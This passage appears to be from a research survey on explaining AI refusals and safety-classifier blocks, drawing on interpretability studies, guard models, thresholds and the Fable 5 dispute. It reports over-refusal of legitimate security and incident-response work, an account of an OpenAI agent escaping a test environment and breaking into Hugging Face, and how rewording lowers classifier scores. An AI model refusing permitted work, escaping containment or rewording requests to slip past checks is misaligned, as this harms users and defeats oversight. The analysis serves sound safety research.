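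Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the source of Lindsey and colleagues' trigonometry experiment, applied a related method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model was asked to write an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The researchers traced a path from features for that specific danger to more general features for harmful requests, and then to features that promote a refusal. They concluded that the model had learned about specific harms during its initial training, and that fine-tuning had combined them into a general category. This is close to the explanation that a developer whose request was denied wants, because it connects part of her request to a particular concern and then to the refusal. However, the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter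 of the prompts they tried.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to summarise a model's refusals in a single equation. Their sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.2-3B had 12,288 features, of which 40 were active at any token. They kept the 75 features whose average activity differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts, and fitted a weighted sum:

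log-probability of opening with "I can't" ≈ w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w₇₅ × feature 75

A positive weight means a feature makes this opening more likely. To test the equation, they chose a cut-off and checked whether the predictions above it matched the model's actual refusals.

| Test prompts | Accuracy of the equation | Accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|
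| Harmful and harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| Harmful only | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful only, half refused and half answered | 63.9% | 50.0% |

The equation partly predicts which harmful prompts the model refuses, but it gets about a third of them wrong, so Habibi and colleagues describe it as a simplified stand-in for the model's decision.

Its largest weights were almost all negative, even though many belonged to features that respond to harmful content. A feature for stereotypes about protected groups, for example, predicted compliance. Habibi and colleagues interpret this as a gap in the model's safety training. If they are right, listing the weights could help a safety team find requests that the model wrongly accepts.

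They then simulated one training step on each of 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones, to see how training examples would change the weights. They measured how much each step changed the activity of the 75 features and the probability of "I can't", then calculated the effect on the equation. Some examples mainly affected features that had little to do with the examples' purpose, and retraining without those examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set. The 200 examples came from public datasets, so the results show how new data would affect the model's refusals but can't identify the examples from which Llama originally learned to refuse.

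### What an opening phrase misses

The equation predicts the probability of a particular opening phrase, but a model can refuse without using that phrase. The best cut-offs were log-probabilities between about −26 and −28, which correspond to a probability of less than one in 100 billion if the logarithms are natural. Since the model refused about 63% of the harmful prompts, it must have opened most of those refusals with other words. Habibi and colleagues also added "I can't provide this." to the start of every refusal in their training examples to match the target, so part of what they measured may be the effect of teaching the model that phrase.

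Other studies identify refusals by how a reply begins, and Siu and colleagues explain how this can misclassify replies. A list of typical refusal openings that includes "I" would count "I can do that!" as a refusal and miss "Here's why I cannot help". It would also miss a partial refusal that begins with help.

A model may also open with a refusal and then comply. Tian and colleagues measured how likely one of their fine-tuned coding models was to begin with a refusal, then read its full responses to 110 harmful requests. For 32 requests, the model was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal, but 22 of those responses went on to provide harmful content. The researchers had deliberately damaged this model's safety training, so the problem is probably rarer in ordinary assistants. Still, an internal measure that accurately predicts the first words of a reply may not predict whether the model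 will provide the code.

### Testing whether the named components are responsible

Explanations from inside a model often name particular neurons or weights, and the evidence for them can be weaker than it looks. Tian and colleagues selected between 1,498 and 4,524 "safety-associated" neurons in each of five models and report that harmful fine-tuning suppressed 44% to 55% of them. But if fine-tuning had moved every neuron up or down at random, it would have suppressed about half, so the percentages alone don't show that these neurons were involved in the loss of refusals.

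In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested such claims by altering the components. Each layer of a model contains tables of weights, and each row of a table produces one number in the output. Setting a row to zero removes its contribution. If a method correctly identifies which rows matter, zeroing the rows it ranks as unimportant should do little damage.

They compared seven rankings. The three simplest ranked rows randomly, by the size of their weights or by their average activity. A fourth, Wanda, multiplied the size of the weights by the size of their inputs. The other three were attribution methods: integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the credit for an output backwards through the layers, and a combination of the two. The table shows the results of silencing the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important in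 Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Stability is the agreement between rankings based on 8 text samples and rankings based on 128, where 1 is perfect.

| Ranking method | Stability | Perplexity after silencing the "unimportant" rows |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activity | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
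| Combined attribution | 0.945 | 66.1 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 |

The two most stable methods were by far the worst. A method can make the same mistake every time, so stability doesn't guarantee that a ranking is reliable, though researchers sometimes treat it as a sign of reliability. The attribution methods did much better, but on this measure LRP was no better than chance at picking rows within a layer. When Eswar and colleagues silenced the same number of rows in each layer but chose them at random, perplexity rose only to 459, less than it rose with LRP's choices.

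They then applied the idea to refusal, using 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to look for rows that promoted a compliant opening more on the harmful prompts than on the harmless ones. If the method had found the right rows, silencing them should make the model refuse harmful prompts without refusing everything else. On Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the rows chosen by any of the three attribution methods raised refusals of hateful and criminal prompts to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Silencing the rows chosen by average activity instead reduced refusals of hateful prompts from 49% to 12%.

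Eswar and colleagues also tested whether the attribution methods had merely found the right layers, in which case any rows in those layers would have worked. They again replaced LRP's rows with random ones from the same layers, using three random sets for each subject.

| Subject of the harmful prompts | Share of rows silenced | Refusals with LRP's rows | Refusals with random rows from the same layers |
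|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

This is strong evidence that the particular rows mattered. Silencing them was *sufficient* to produce refusals, but Eswar and colleagues did not test whether the rows are *necessary*, and another result suggests that they aren't. Integrated gradients and LRP shared only 3% to 6% of their top-ranked rows, yet silencing either set produced refusals. Like the toy policy's two rules, each set was sufficient on its own, so anyone who presented one list as the mechanism of refusal would have to explain why an almost entirely different list works too.

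The edits also create new refusals, so they don't show why the original model refused a particular request. They are imprecise too, raising refusals from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a separate set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful. The hate and crime edits lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points, and the medical and legal edits largely destroyed the model's general abilities.

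The result may also not apply widely. The five subjects did not include coding, and the check with random rows covered only LRP on Llama-3.1-8B. Neither attribution method was consistently better across four models, so a safety team would have to repeat the audit on its own model. The researchers selected rows by their effect on opening words, and the program that counted refusals was also sensitive to typical phrasing. However, the edits for hate and crime also worked on a separate benchmark with 45 categories of harm. The researchers say that the most stable method reduced refusals, but Wanda was the most stable in their results, and they never tested it on refusal.

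### Scoring a whole vocabulary

Campbell and colleagues examined only 11 security terms. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) used a refusal direction to score 71,583 words. The score, which they call the model's "fear" of a word, measures only how far the word moves the activations.

They built the direction from individual words instead of whole requests. They added a harm-related word, such as "bomb", to the end of each of 96 prompts, then did the same with a neutral word of similar length, such as "garden". The direction is the difference in activations between the two versions, averaged over 24 pairs of words. Because the prompt is the same in both versions, this method removes most of the differences in topic that affect other refusal directions. Different harm words moved the activations in similar ways, and 21 of the 24 had a cosine similarity of at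 least 0.82 to the average.

Each word in the vocabulary for Qwen3.5-4B was scored by how far it moved the model's activations when added to 48 harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse. Sexual terms and slurs scored highest. Weapon and cybersecurity words such as "gun" and "hack" scored lower, but still well above average.

The scores predicted how the model responded to new prompts. Zhang and colleagues picked 40 words from across the table and added them to prompts that the model refused about half the time. The highest-scoring group raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points, and the lowest-scoring group lowered it by about 17. The rank correlation between score and effect was 0.92. In seven other open models, each with its own table, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

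The study also partly shows how a word leads to a refusal. At the position of the harm word, the change in activations was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. Just before the model replied, the part of the change common to all harm words was larger and predicted refusal much better. The model therefore seems to convert many different words into a similar signal after reading them.

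It is less clear that the model reacts to words regardless of what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues say that the added word leaves the request unchanged, and the model could often identify the word that didn't belong when asked in a separate chat. But when they added the ten highest-scoring words from a second table to other harmless prompts, the model treated the word as part of the request in nearly all the resulting refusals, so it may well have been responding to a changed request. Their other experiment avoids this problem. They took harmless requests that the models had refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that kept the meaning. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across the eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by 2 points at most.

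They also tried 24 hand-picked words suggesting ideas such as authorization, defensive work or education, but no group of these words reliably reduced refusals in Qwen3.5-4B. This fits the evidence that stating one's authorization often doesn't help.

A word's score depends on the prompts used to measure it. The second table, which used harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B normally answers, had a correlation of only 0.32 with the first. "Bomb" ranked above 97% of words in one table and 70% in the other. So a developer can't look up "exploit" in a table and conclude that it caused her refusal. Someone would have to measure how far the word moves the activations in her own request, then resend the request to confirm that the refusal rate changes too.

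### Features that are hard to interpret

Critics of this approach doubt that features represent what their labels suggest. One of Habibi and colleagues' features responds both to requests for conspiracy theories and to tasks that involve extracting the subject lines of corporate emails, so an explanation that cited it would confuse a developer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes more general problems. A specialised feature can activate in place of a broader one in some cases, so the broader feature may be inactive even when its concept is present. In some experiments, features from randomised models scored about as well as features from trained models on standard measures of interpretability.

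Intervening on a feature doesn't always show whether a model normally uses it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model hadn't been using, so the result didn't reveal how the model normally reached its answer. A model may also have a second route that hides the effect of removing a feature it does use.

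Researchers who use sparse autoencoders can reply that these are reasons for better tests. A label predicts which texts will activate the feature, so researchers can check it on new examples, including ones chosen to look misleadingly similar. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend both this and comparing the results with those of simpler methods, which sometimes score higher. In one benchmark on controlling the language of a model's answers, a difference between averages scored 84.5 and a version built from sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3, though the two used different layers.

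For coding refusals, Tian and colleagues' probes show that a model has information about harm, but not what that information consists of. Features might show this, and a study of code correctness suggests how to look for them and how the results might mislead. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, gave Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, short Python problems and looked for features that differed between correct and incorrect solutions. Someone studying refusals could give a model security requests and look for features that differed between the ones it refused and the ones it answered.

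One of their features distinguished incorrect programs from correct ones only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.6, even though it flagged 98.5% of the incorrect programs and 70% of the programs it flagged were incorrect. Judging from their other figures, more than half of the programs were incorrect, so a feature that flagged almost every program would have done nearly as well on those two measures. Similarly, a feature that seemed to predict refusals could be responding to anything related to security.

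Tahimic and Cheng also removed a feature that they associated with correct code. This broke 84% of the programs that had been correct, compared with 19% when they removed an unrelated feature. But the model often produced comments or nothing at all, so the feature may be needed to write any code, correct or not. A study of refusals would need the same kind of control, and a check that the model can still do ordinary work after the edit.

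### Small models and closed models

Most of these results come from open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest model Zhang and colleagues tested had 27 billion. The broad findings recur in models from several companies, but the details vary much more. Eswar and colleagues' best attribution method differed between models, as did Zhang and colleagues' word scores. We can reasonably expect Claude and GPT-6 Astra to have internal directions related to refusal too, but we can't use Llama's features or Qwen's word scores to explain their refusals.

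Access is the more serious obstacle, because a developer who receives a refusal from Claude can't record its activations, and neither can an outside auditor unless Anthropic allows it. Tian and colleagues left closed models to future work. The companies can record activations in their own models, as Anthropic did in its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI already runs classifiers on activations as part of its safeguards. They could measure how the refusal score changes when they remove a suspicious file from a request, which may reveal small effects that would otherwise take hundreds of requests to detect. An outsider could then check the company's prediction by sending the request with and without the file, but would still have to trust the company's account of what happened inside the model.

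## Whether the verdicts of separate safety classifiers can be explained

A refusal comes from the model the developer is talking to, but a block comes from a separate network with its own weights, which can stop a request before the model writes anything. If the developer with the stalled security scan asks Claude why a classifier stopped him, Claude has the text of the conversation and perhaps a notice that a classifier intervened, but no record of the classifier's calculations. Its explanation is therefore a guess, no better informed than his own. If the system has switched to a fallback model, the model he asks took no part in the first attempt.

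The model's chain of thought can't explain a classifier's block unless the classifier reacted to the chain of thought itself. Counterfactual tests still work, as does examining the classifier's internals for those who have access to them. Some classifiers also write reasons for their verdicts, but these raise the same doubts as a model's written reasons.

### From a written policy to a verdict

Anthropic has published what it wants Fable 5's classifiers to block, but quoting the matching line doesn't explain how a classifier reached its verdict, because a trained classifier doesn't look requests up in the policy. In the usual design, people or other models label a large set of examples according to the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match most of the labels. The weights then determine the verdict on every new request, including requests that nobody had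 in mind when writing the policy.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) shows how little a classifier's results depend on any single training label. Na trained LeanGuard, a small open classifier, on 127,465 labelled conversations, then retrained it with some labels deliberately made wrong. With 30% of the labels wrong, its F1 score on public moderation tests fell only from 83.0 to 80.6. F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of flagged items that are harmful, and a perfect score is 100.

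This robustness is useful, but it also means we can't expect to find the one rule or example that decided a case. Na's errors tended to cancel out because they were random, which consistent errors don't do. If labellers marked every file of attack strings as harmful, whatever its purpose, the classifier would learn to do the same, and nobody could discover this by reading the policy.

### How a threshold turns a score into a block

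Many classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses a threshold above which the system blocks the request. In an invented example, a classifier gives the developer's request for a scan a score of 0.30. The system allows the request on the provider's older model, where the threshold is 0.50, but blocks it on the new model, where the threshold is 0.20. The classifier's weights are the same in both cases.

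Suppose the provider chose the stricter threshold after testing both on 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 95 | 5 | 600 |

The stricter threshold stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 500 more harmless ones, which is a sensible trade if letting one harmful request through is more than about 33 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The requests that score between 0.20 and 0.50 fall in the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the provider has chosen to block. In this example, 97% of them are harmless, so a score of 0.30 doesn't mean that a request has a 30% chance of being harmful. We can read a score as a probability only if somebody has checked it against real outcomes.

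Anthropic describes the same arrangement for Fable 5. A request must look "very clearly safe" to get through. The company made the margin larger than for its previous models, accepting that this would block more benign requests. Its description includes no thresholds or error rates, so the numbers above are only illustrative.

An honest explanation of the invented block might read:

> A separate classifier, not the model, stopped this request. It scored your conversation 0.30 for cyber misuse, and on this model we block everything above 0.20. Our older model has a limit of 0.50 and would have accepted the request. About 97% of the requests we block between those two limits are harmless, and yours may well be one of them. We accept these mistakes to stop more attacks. When we rescored the conversation without the file "old_payloads.txt", the score fell to 0.08.

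This message gives two causes, the content that produced the score and the threshold the company chose. A notice saying only that the request might enable cyber harm would omit the threshold, which is the only reason the same request passes on the older model. The message's last sentence reports a counterfactual test and gives the developer something to do. The message still doesn't explain why the attack strings raised the score. Someone would have to investigate the inside of the classifier to find out.

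A provider can explain a block more easily than a refusal in one respect. A classifier like LeanGuard processes its input in a single pass and doesn't sample its answer, so the provider can measure a file's effect by scoring the conversation twice, with and without the file, instead of resending it hundreds of times. Outsiders can't do this because they see only the verdict. If removing a file lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.25, the system would still block the request, and outsiders would see no effect.

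The distance between the score and the threshold should also show how close the case was, but this depends on the classifier. Na compared LeanGuard with GuardReasoner, a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. GuardReasoner's scores clustered near 0 and 1, which makes close cases hard to recognise. When Na set the thresholds so that each classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless content, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful content and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. Even LeanGuard missed more than half at that setting, which gives a provider worried about attacks a reason to accept more false positives.

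### What the classifier received, and when

A useful explanation has to specify which text the classifier scored, because the trigger may be in an earlier turn or a file, while the developer will naturally look for it in his last message. Long inputs make this harder. LeanGuard needs only 512 tokens to match GuardReasoner's smallest version, which Na attributes to most public test items being short or having the decisive content near the beginning. A coding session can be far longer, so a classifier has to either accept all of the text or work on pieces of it. If it works on pieces, the verdict may depend on where they begin and end.

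The trigger may also be something the model has just written. If a classifier stops an answer halfway through a function, the request explains the block only indirectly. The same request could succeed on a second try because the model happens to write the function differently. To test such a block properly, the provider would have to keep the partial answer fixed while changing other parts of the conversation.

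Safety classifiers also seem to judge a model's output less reliably than they judge requests. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts in English and Chinese and on the reasoning and answers that four models produced in response. The guards' average F1 was 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on final answers and 66.3 on reasoning. The test covered general harms such as extremism and hate speech, so the figures for code could be quite different.

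Verdicts are also hard to explain because a provider can replace the classifier between the block and the investigation. Anthropic's policy sometimes requires a change, because it depends partly on which vulnerabilities other models can find. Anthropic's post on Fable 5's safeguards also proposes a scale for rating jailbreaks, with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, as an example. A technique that made a model find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have counted as severe. The same technique would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, a classifier ought to block some searches for vulnerabilities this year and allow them later. An explanation should therefore include the date and the classifier's version. Unless the provider keeps old versions, nobody can repeat the original test.

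### Guards that explain their verdicts

Some guard models write explanations of their own verdicts. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents one that handles text, images, video and audio. It outputs a label, the categories of harm and a written critique, which the paper describes as an intermediate representation of the model's decision process. But the paper lists the critique after the label, and if the guard also writes them in that order, the critique can't have affected the label.

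The way OmniGuard learned to write critiques is another reason for doubt. For text, Zhu and colleagues gave a larger model each example with its correct label and asked it to explain the label. They then trained OmniGuard to reproduce the labels, categories and critiques. A critique could do well under this training by resembling the larger model's explanation, even if it didn't identify what led OmniGuard to its own label.

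Wu and colleagues tested the explanations of three other guards, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and a guard called YuFeng-XGuard. These two labelled prompts well, with F1 scores of 87 and 88. But no guard scored above 15% on how far the evidence in its explanations overlapped with the evidence annotators had marked in the text.

That figure probably makes the explanations look worse than they are. The measure compares individual tokens and penalises length. If the marked evidence is 8 tokens long and a guard quotes all of it in an explanation of 100 tokens, then:

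overlap score = 2 × 8 / (8 + 100) ≈ 15%

If the comparison used whole explanations, even a good explanation could score this low. Most of the annotators were language models. A low score means that a guard cited different passages from the ones the annotators chose, but we can't tell from it which passages caused the guard's verdict.

Wu and colleagues' results on categories are easier to interpret. When the guards had to name the type of harm in a prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 was 62 and YuFeng-XGuard's was 53, well below their scores for deciding whether the prompt was harmful. A guard can therefore correctly flag a prompt as harmful but name the wrong type of harm. Anthropic may avoid this problem by running several classifiers that each detect one type of harm. If so, the word "cyber" in a notice could indicate which classifier stopped the request.

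Some newer guards reason in activations instead of text. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, started with a guard that writes the best case that a request is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. They then trained a second guard, LR-Guard, to replace this text with the activations of 32 learned slots in its input. LR-Guard writes the text only if someone asks for it.

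This would suit a coding assistant, because most verdicts never need an explanation. LR-Guard reached its basic decision in about 0.07 seconds, while the guard that wrote everything out took 9.4 seconds. When LR-Guard also produced its full output and all three passages, it took 2.8 seconds.

The reconstructed passages come after the decision and don't influence it, but the slots do. When Islam and colleagues replaced the activations in the slots with those from a request that had the opposite label, LR-Guard generally became less confident in the correct answer. This doesn't show that the passages accurately describe what happens in the slots. They trained the reconstruction to match the first guard's text and judged it mainly by how similar the two texts were (0.83 to 0.89, where 1 is identical in meaning), so a high score shows that LR-Guard can write what the first guard would have written.

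The part of LR-Guard that writes such passages has access to the request as well as the slots, so it could also produce them more simply, by composing a sensible argument from the request alone. Islam and colleagues could test this by swapping the slots again and checking whether the passages change along with the verdict.

### Whether reasoning improves the verdict

If a guard needed to write out its reasoning to reach a good verdict, that reasoning would be more likely to be the cause of the verdict. Na tested whether guards need this step by training two versions of each base model on the same data. One version learned to write its reasoning and then the label, and the other learned to write only the label. The table gives the average F1 over three runs.

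| Base model | Reasoning, then label | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 72.97 | 80.02 |

Reasoning made no difference to the Llama model's performance and made the smaller T5 model's much worse, although Na gives the T5 result less weight because other features of that model may explain the drop. LeanGuard, which has a different design and generates no text, averaged 82.90, while the published version of GuardReasoner closest in size to the Llama model scored 82.05.

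So a guard doesn't need to write reasoning to label general harms accurately. It might still rely on its reasoning when it does write some, because two guards can be equally accurate and reach their verdicts in different ways. To test this, Na had the reasoning guard write its reasoning again several times for each input and took the majority verdict. The majority verdict differed from the original for only 5.08% of inputs, and Na concludes that the guard effectively decides first and justifies the decision afterwards.

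The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a guard that made the same argument every time would reach the same verdict even if the verdict depended entirely on that argument. Editing the reasoning, as in the experiment suggested earlier for refusals, would be a stronger test. Na's other measurement is more direct evidence. A probe trained to read the verdict from the guard's activations had about the same confidence score for harm early in the reasoning as at the end (0.67 at both points), which suggests that the verdict was largely settled before the guard wrote its reasons.

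In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) take the opposite view and say that guards trained on reasoning do significantly better than guards that only classify. Their guard, CoLaGuard, learns from written reasoning and then replaces it with six hidden steps. It beat Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 by 8.24 F1 points. But the two guards also had different training data, so we can't credit the whole gap to reasoning, a problem that Na's comparison avoids.

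The two studies agree about explanations more than they seem to. CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner's accuracy without writing any rationale as it made its decisions. Sai and colleagues believe that its hidden steps do useful reasoning. Whether or not they do, the written text wasn't necessary, so a developer who receives a rationale along with a block can't assume that the rationale produced the verdict.

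Cyber policies may be an exception. Na tested small guard models on general moderation questions, which usually take one step, and expects reasoning to help more when a policy has several steps or requires looking something up. Anthropic's policy on vulnerability finding is an example because it depends on what other models could find, which a classifier can't tell from the request alone.

### What a rationale is still good for

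Na accepts that a rationale can be valuable even if it doesn't affect the verdict, because an operator can audit it. Na suggests using a fast classifier for every request and writing an explanation afterwards only when somebody asks for one.

A rationale can help with an appeal even if it doesn't identify what triggered the block, because the reviewer has to decide whether the block was right. If the stated reason is one line in a test file, she can check that line without reading the whole project. If the stated reason is that the project contains ransomware and she finds none, she has a good reason to lift the block.

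A guard trained to justify its labels may also justify the wrong ones, and a busy reviewer may find the justification convincing. LR-Guard's format seems better because it includes the strongest argument that the request is safe. An experiment could determine which format is more useful by giving reviewers a mix of correct and mistaken blocks, with different kinds of rationale or none, and counting how many correct and mistaken blocks they reverse in each case.

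A developer deciding what to change and a safety team trying to fix the classifier both need to know what actually caused the block. The provider could often test a rationale by removing the passage it cites and scoring the conversation again. If the score hardly changes, the provider shouldn't present that passage as the reason for the block.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 shows how hard it is for outsiders to explain why a classifier blocked a request. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, presented it as capable enough to help with advanced cybersecurity tasks. It also gave the model a wider safety margin than its predecessors, so people doing defensive work would be blocked more often. The classifiers may block harmless work because they react to alarming words, but Anthropic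 says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless.

These explanations concern different parts of the system. Sensitivity to words affects the score, while the margin determines what the provider does with it. Suppose the word "exploit" raises the score of a harmless request from 0.10 to 0.30. The request still passes at a threshold of 0.50, but if the provider lowers the threshold to 0.20, the word gets it blocked. The developer could then get the request through by deleting the word, and the provider could let it through by restoring the old threshold, so both explanations are correct.

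There is little public evidence on the effect of wording. Willison (2026) quotes an *Atlantic* article in which the security expert Katie Moussouris says that Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security issues but complied with a request to fix it. The difference might be due to the words "security issues", or to Anthropic's policy, which treats fixing simple flaws as benign and finding flaws as dual use. Her account also doesn't establish whether a classifier or the model itself was responsible for the refusal.

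The most serious reported case is an investigation at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. *The story behind the intelligence*, a newsletter from Cisco's security research group Talos, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data during a breach, which delayed the company's response. *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Claude Opus and Fable declined much of the work of reconstructing the attack, and Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Antipov adds that OpenAI had switched off its own safety classifiers for the test to measure what its models could do.

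Antipov writes that the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart almost like using it. That is plausible, because evidence from a break-in contains the attacker's commands and code, which look much the same whether someone wants to understand or reuse them. In its list for Fable 5, however, Anthropic counts incident response, log analysis and malware reverse engineering as benign, and says that any blocks on such work are probably false positives caused by the safety margin. If Fable's classifiers stopped the investigation, they failed by Anthropic's own standard, though the company had knowingly accepted that such failures would happen.

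But neither account shows that classifiers were responsible. The models themselves may have refused, in which case the margin is irrelevant. Claude Opus was also involved, and if it was one of the earlier models with a narrower margin, the width of Fable's margin can't be the whole explanation.

Cisco Talos calls the burden of such denials a "safety penalty" and warns that a provider's update could break a security team's work overnight. *The safety penalty* advises organisations to monitor how often models refuse their requests. These records would show how large the problem is and whether an update made it worse, but not the cause, unless organisations also separated blocks from refusals and recorded what kind of work each request involved.

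### Data that would settle it

Anthropic could test whether Fable's classifiers react mainly to wording by scoring matched requests. For example, it could describe a routine log analysis and a plan to steal passwords, each once in plain language and once with security terms. The invented scores below show what it might find.

| Request | If words matter most | If the task matters most |
|---|---|---|
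| Log analysis, plain language | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Log analysis, security terms | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Password theft, plain language | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Password theft, security terms | 0.80 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.20, the first classifier blocks the log analysis only when it contains security terms, and it lets the password theft through when the attacker avoids them. The second blocks all four requests, so rewording a request helps only with the first. Raising the threshold to 0.50 would allow both versions of the log analysis under either classifier, so the low threshold contributes to the false positives of both.

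Outsiders could run a version of this test without seeing the scores, because the two classifiers give different verdicts on the requests in plain language. They would need many different pairs and Anthropic's permission to send the harmful requests. Campbell and colleagues' competition data can't replace the test, since it covers refusals by older models, not blocks by Fable's classifiers.

Only Anthropic can measure the effect of the margin. It could take a random sample of the requests that Fable's classifiers blocked and work out which would have passed at the threshold for an earlier model. Independent security experts could then label the sample, along with some requests that passed, without knowing the verdicts. This would show what share of the blocked requests was harmless and how many harmful ones the wider margin had stopped. The results for incident response and log analysis would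 matter most, because Anthropic has said it doesn't intend to block requests for either.

For the Hugging Face case, the company's API records might be enough. A stop reason can help identify a classifier's block, but Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent, so somebody would also have to check whether the model had written its own refusal. Anthropic could then rescore the blocked requests with the version of the classifier that was running in July, if it has kept a copy.

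## Whether an acceptance can be explained in the same way as a refusal

A coding assistant usually gives a reason when it refuses a request, even if only a vague one, but when it accepts, it usually just delivers the code. Suppose someone asks for a script that collects the saved passwords from every laptop in an office. An IT department might want this before moving its staff to a password manager, and so might a thief. The assistant writes the script. It may have considered the risk and judged the request harmless, perhaps because the project contained the company's migration plan. It may instead have looked for a risk and missed it, or not looked for one at all. The script could be identical in all three cases, so nobody can tell from the code which one happened.

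Acceptances also follow a different logic from denials. Under the toy policy, the model denies a request if either E (a request for an exploit) or T (no evidence that the user owns the target) is present, so one fact can correctly explain a denial. It accepts only if both are absent. For a request with neither, "Why did it accept?" has one answer, the absence of E and T together, while "Why didn't it deny?" has two, since adding either fact would have produced a denial. The pattern is reversed for a request with both.

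A complete explanation of why a language model accepted a request would have to cover every consideration that could have led it to refuse but didn't, and nobody can list those for a model with learned weights.

### Whether an acceptance needs an explanation

On one view, an acceptance is only the absence of a refusal and needs no explanation. A model asked to sort a list of names doesn't consider whether to refuse, because nothing in the request gives it a reason to. Under the toy policy, "no rule matched" is a true and complete account of any acceptance. Asking a model for a further reason could even be harmful, because it may make one up, as Rastogi's models sometimes seemed to.

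This argument works for sorting names but not for the password script. "No rule matched" is informative under the toy policy because the program checked both rules, but for a language model, "nothing triggered a refusal" may only mean that the model never checked for a reason to refuse. If someone later uses the script in a theft, an auditor needs to know what went wrong, because each failure has a different fix. If the assistant relied on a forged migration plan, the company should reconsider what counts as evidence of permission. If the assistant checked for risk but missed it, it may need more training on similar requests. If it never checked, the company may have to add a step that makes it check.

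Mistaken acceptances are also less likely to be discovered than mistaken denials, because a developer whose request is denied may complain, but a thief who gets his script won't. It therefore seems sensible to investigate the acceptances that produced harmful code and a random sample of the rest, and to leave the others unexplained. But a company can't know in advance which acceptances it will need to investigate, so it would have to keep some record of all of them.

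### How researchers measure acceptance

Researchers usually measure acceptance by sending models a collection of malicious requests and counting the refusals. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen such collections published between 2023 and 2025. The table gives results from six of them.

| Collection | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RMCBench (2024) | 11 | Refused 28.71% of requests |
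| MalwareBench (2025) | 29 | Refused 60.93% of plain requests |
| MOCHA (2025) | 20 | Refused 13.0–54.5% (closed models) and 2.5–49.0% (open models) |
| CIRCLE (2025) | 7 | Refused 7.1% (o4-mini) and 0.5% (GPT-4.1) of requests to run code that exhausts computing resources |
| Scam2Prompt (2025) | 11 | Wrote malicious code for 12.7–43.8% of ordinary-looking requests |
| JAWS-Bench (2025) | 7, working as agents | Accepted 61% of written requests |

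Young and Moody warn against comparing these percentages, because the collections contain different kinds of requests and count refusals differently.

RMCBench shows how much the form of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. The models it tested refused 40.36% of requests made in words but only 11.52% of those that came with existing code to complete or change. Those models date from 2024 or earlier. The closest thing to an update is JAWS-Bench, from October 2025, which reused 182 of RMCBench's written requests. The agents it tested accepted 61%, so they refused at most 39%, about the same as in 2024. The models might have refused more outside the agent software, since JAWS-Bench found that attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often inside it.

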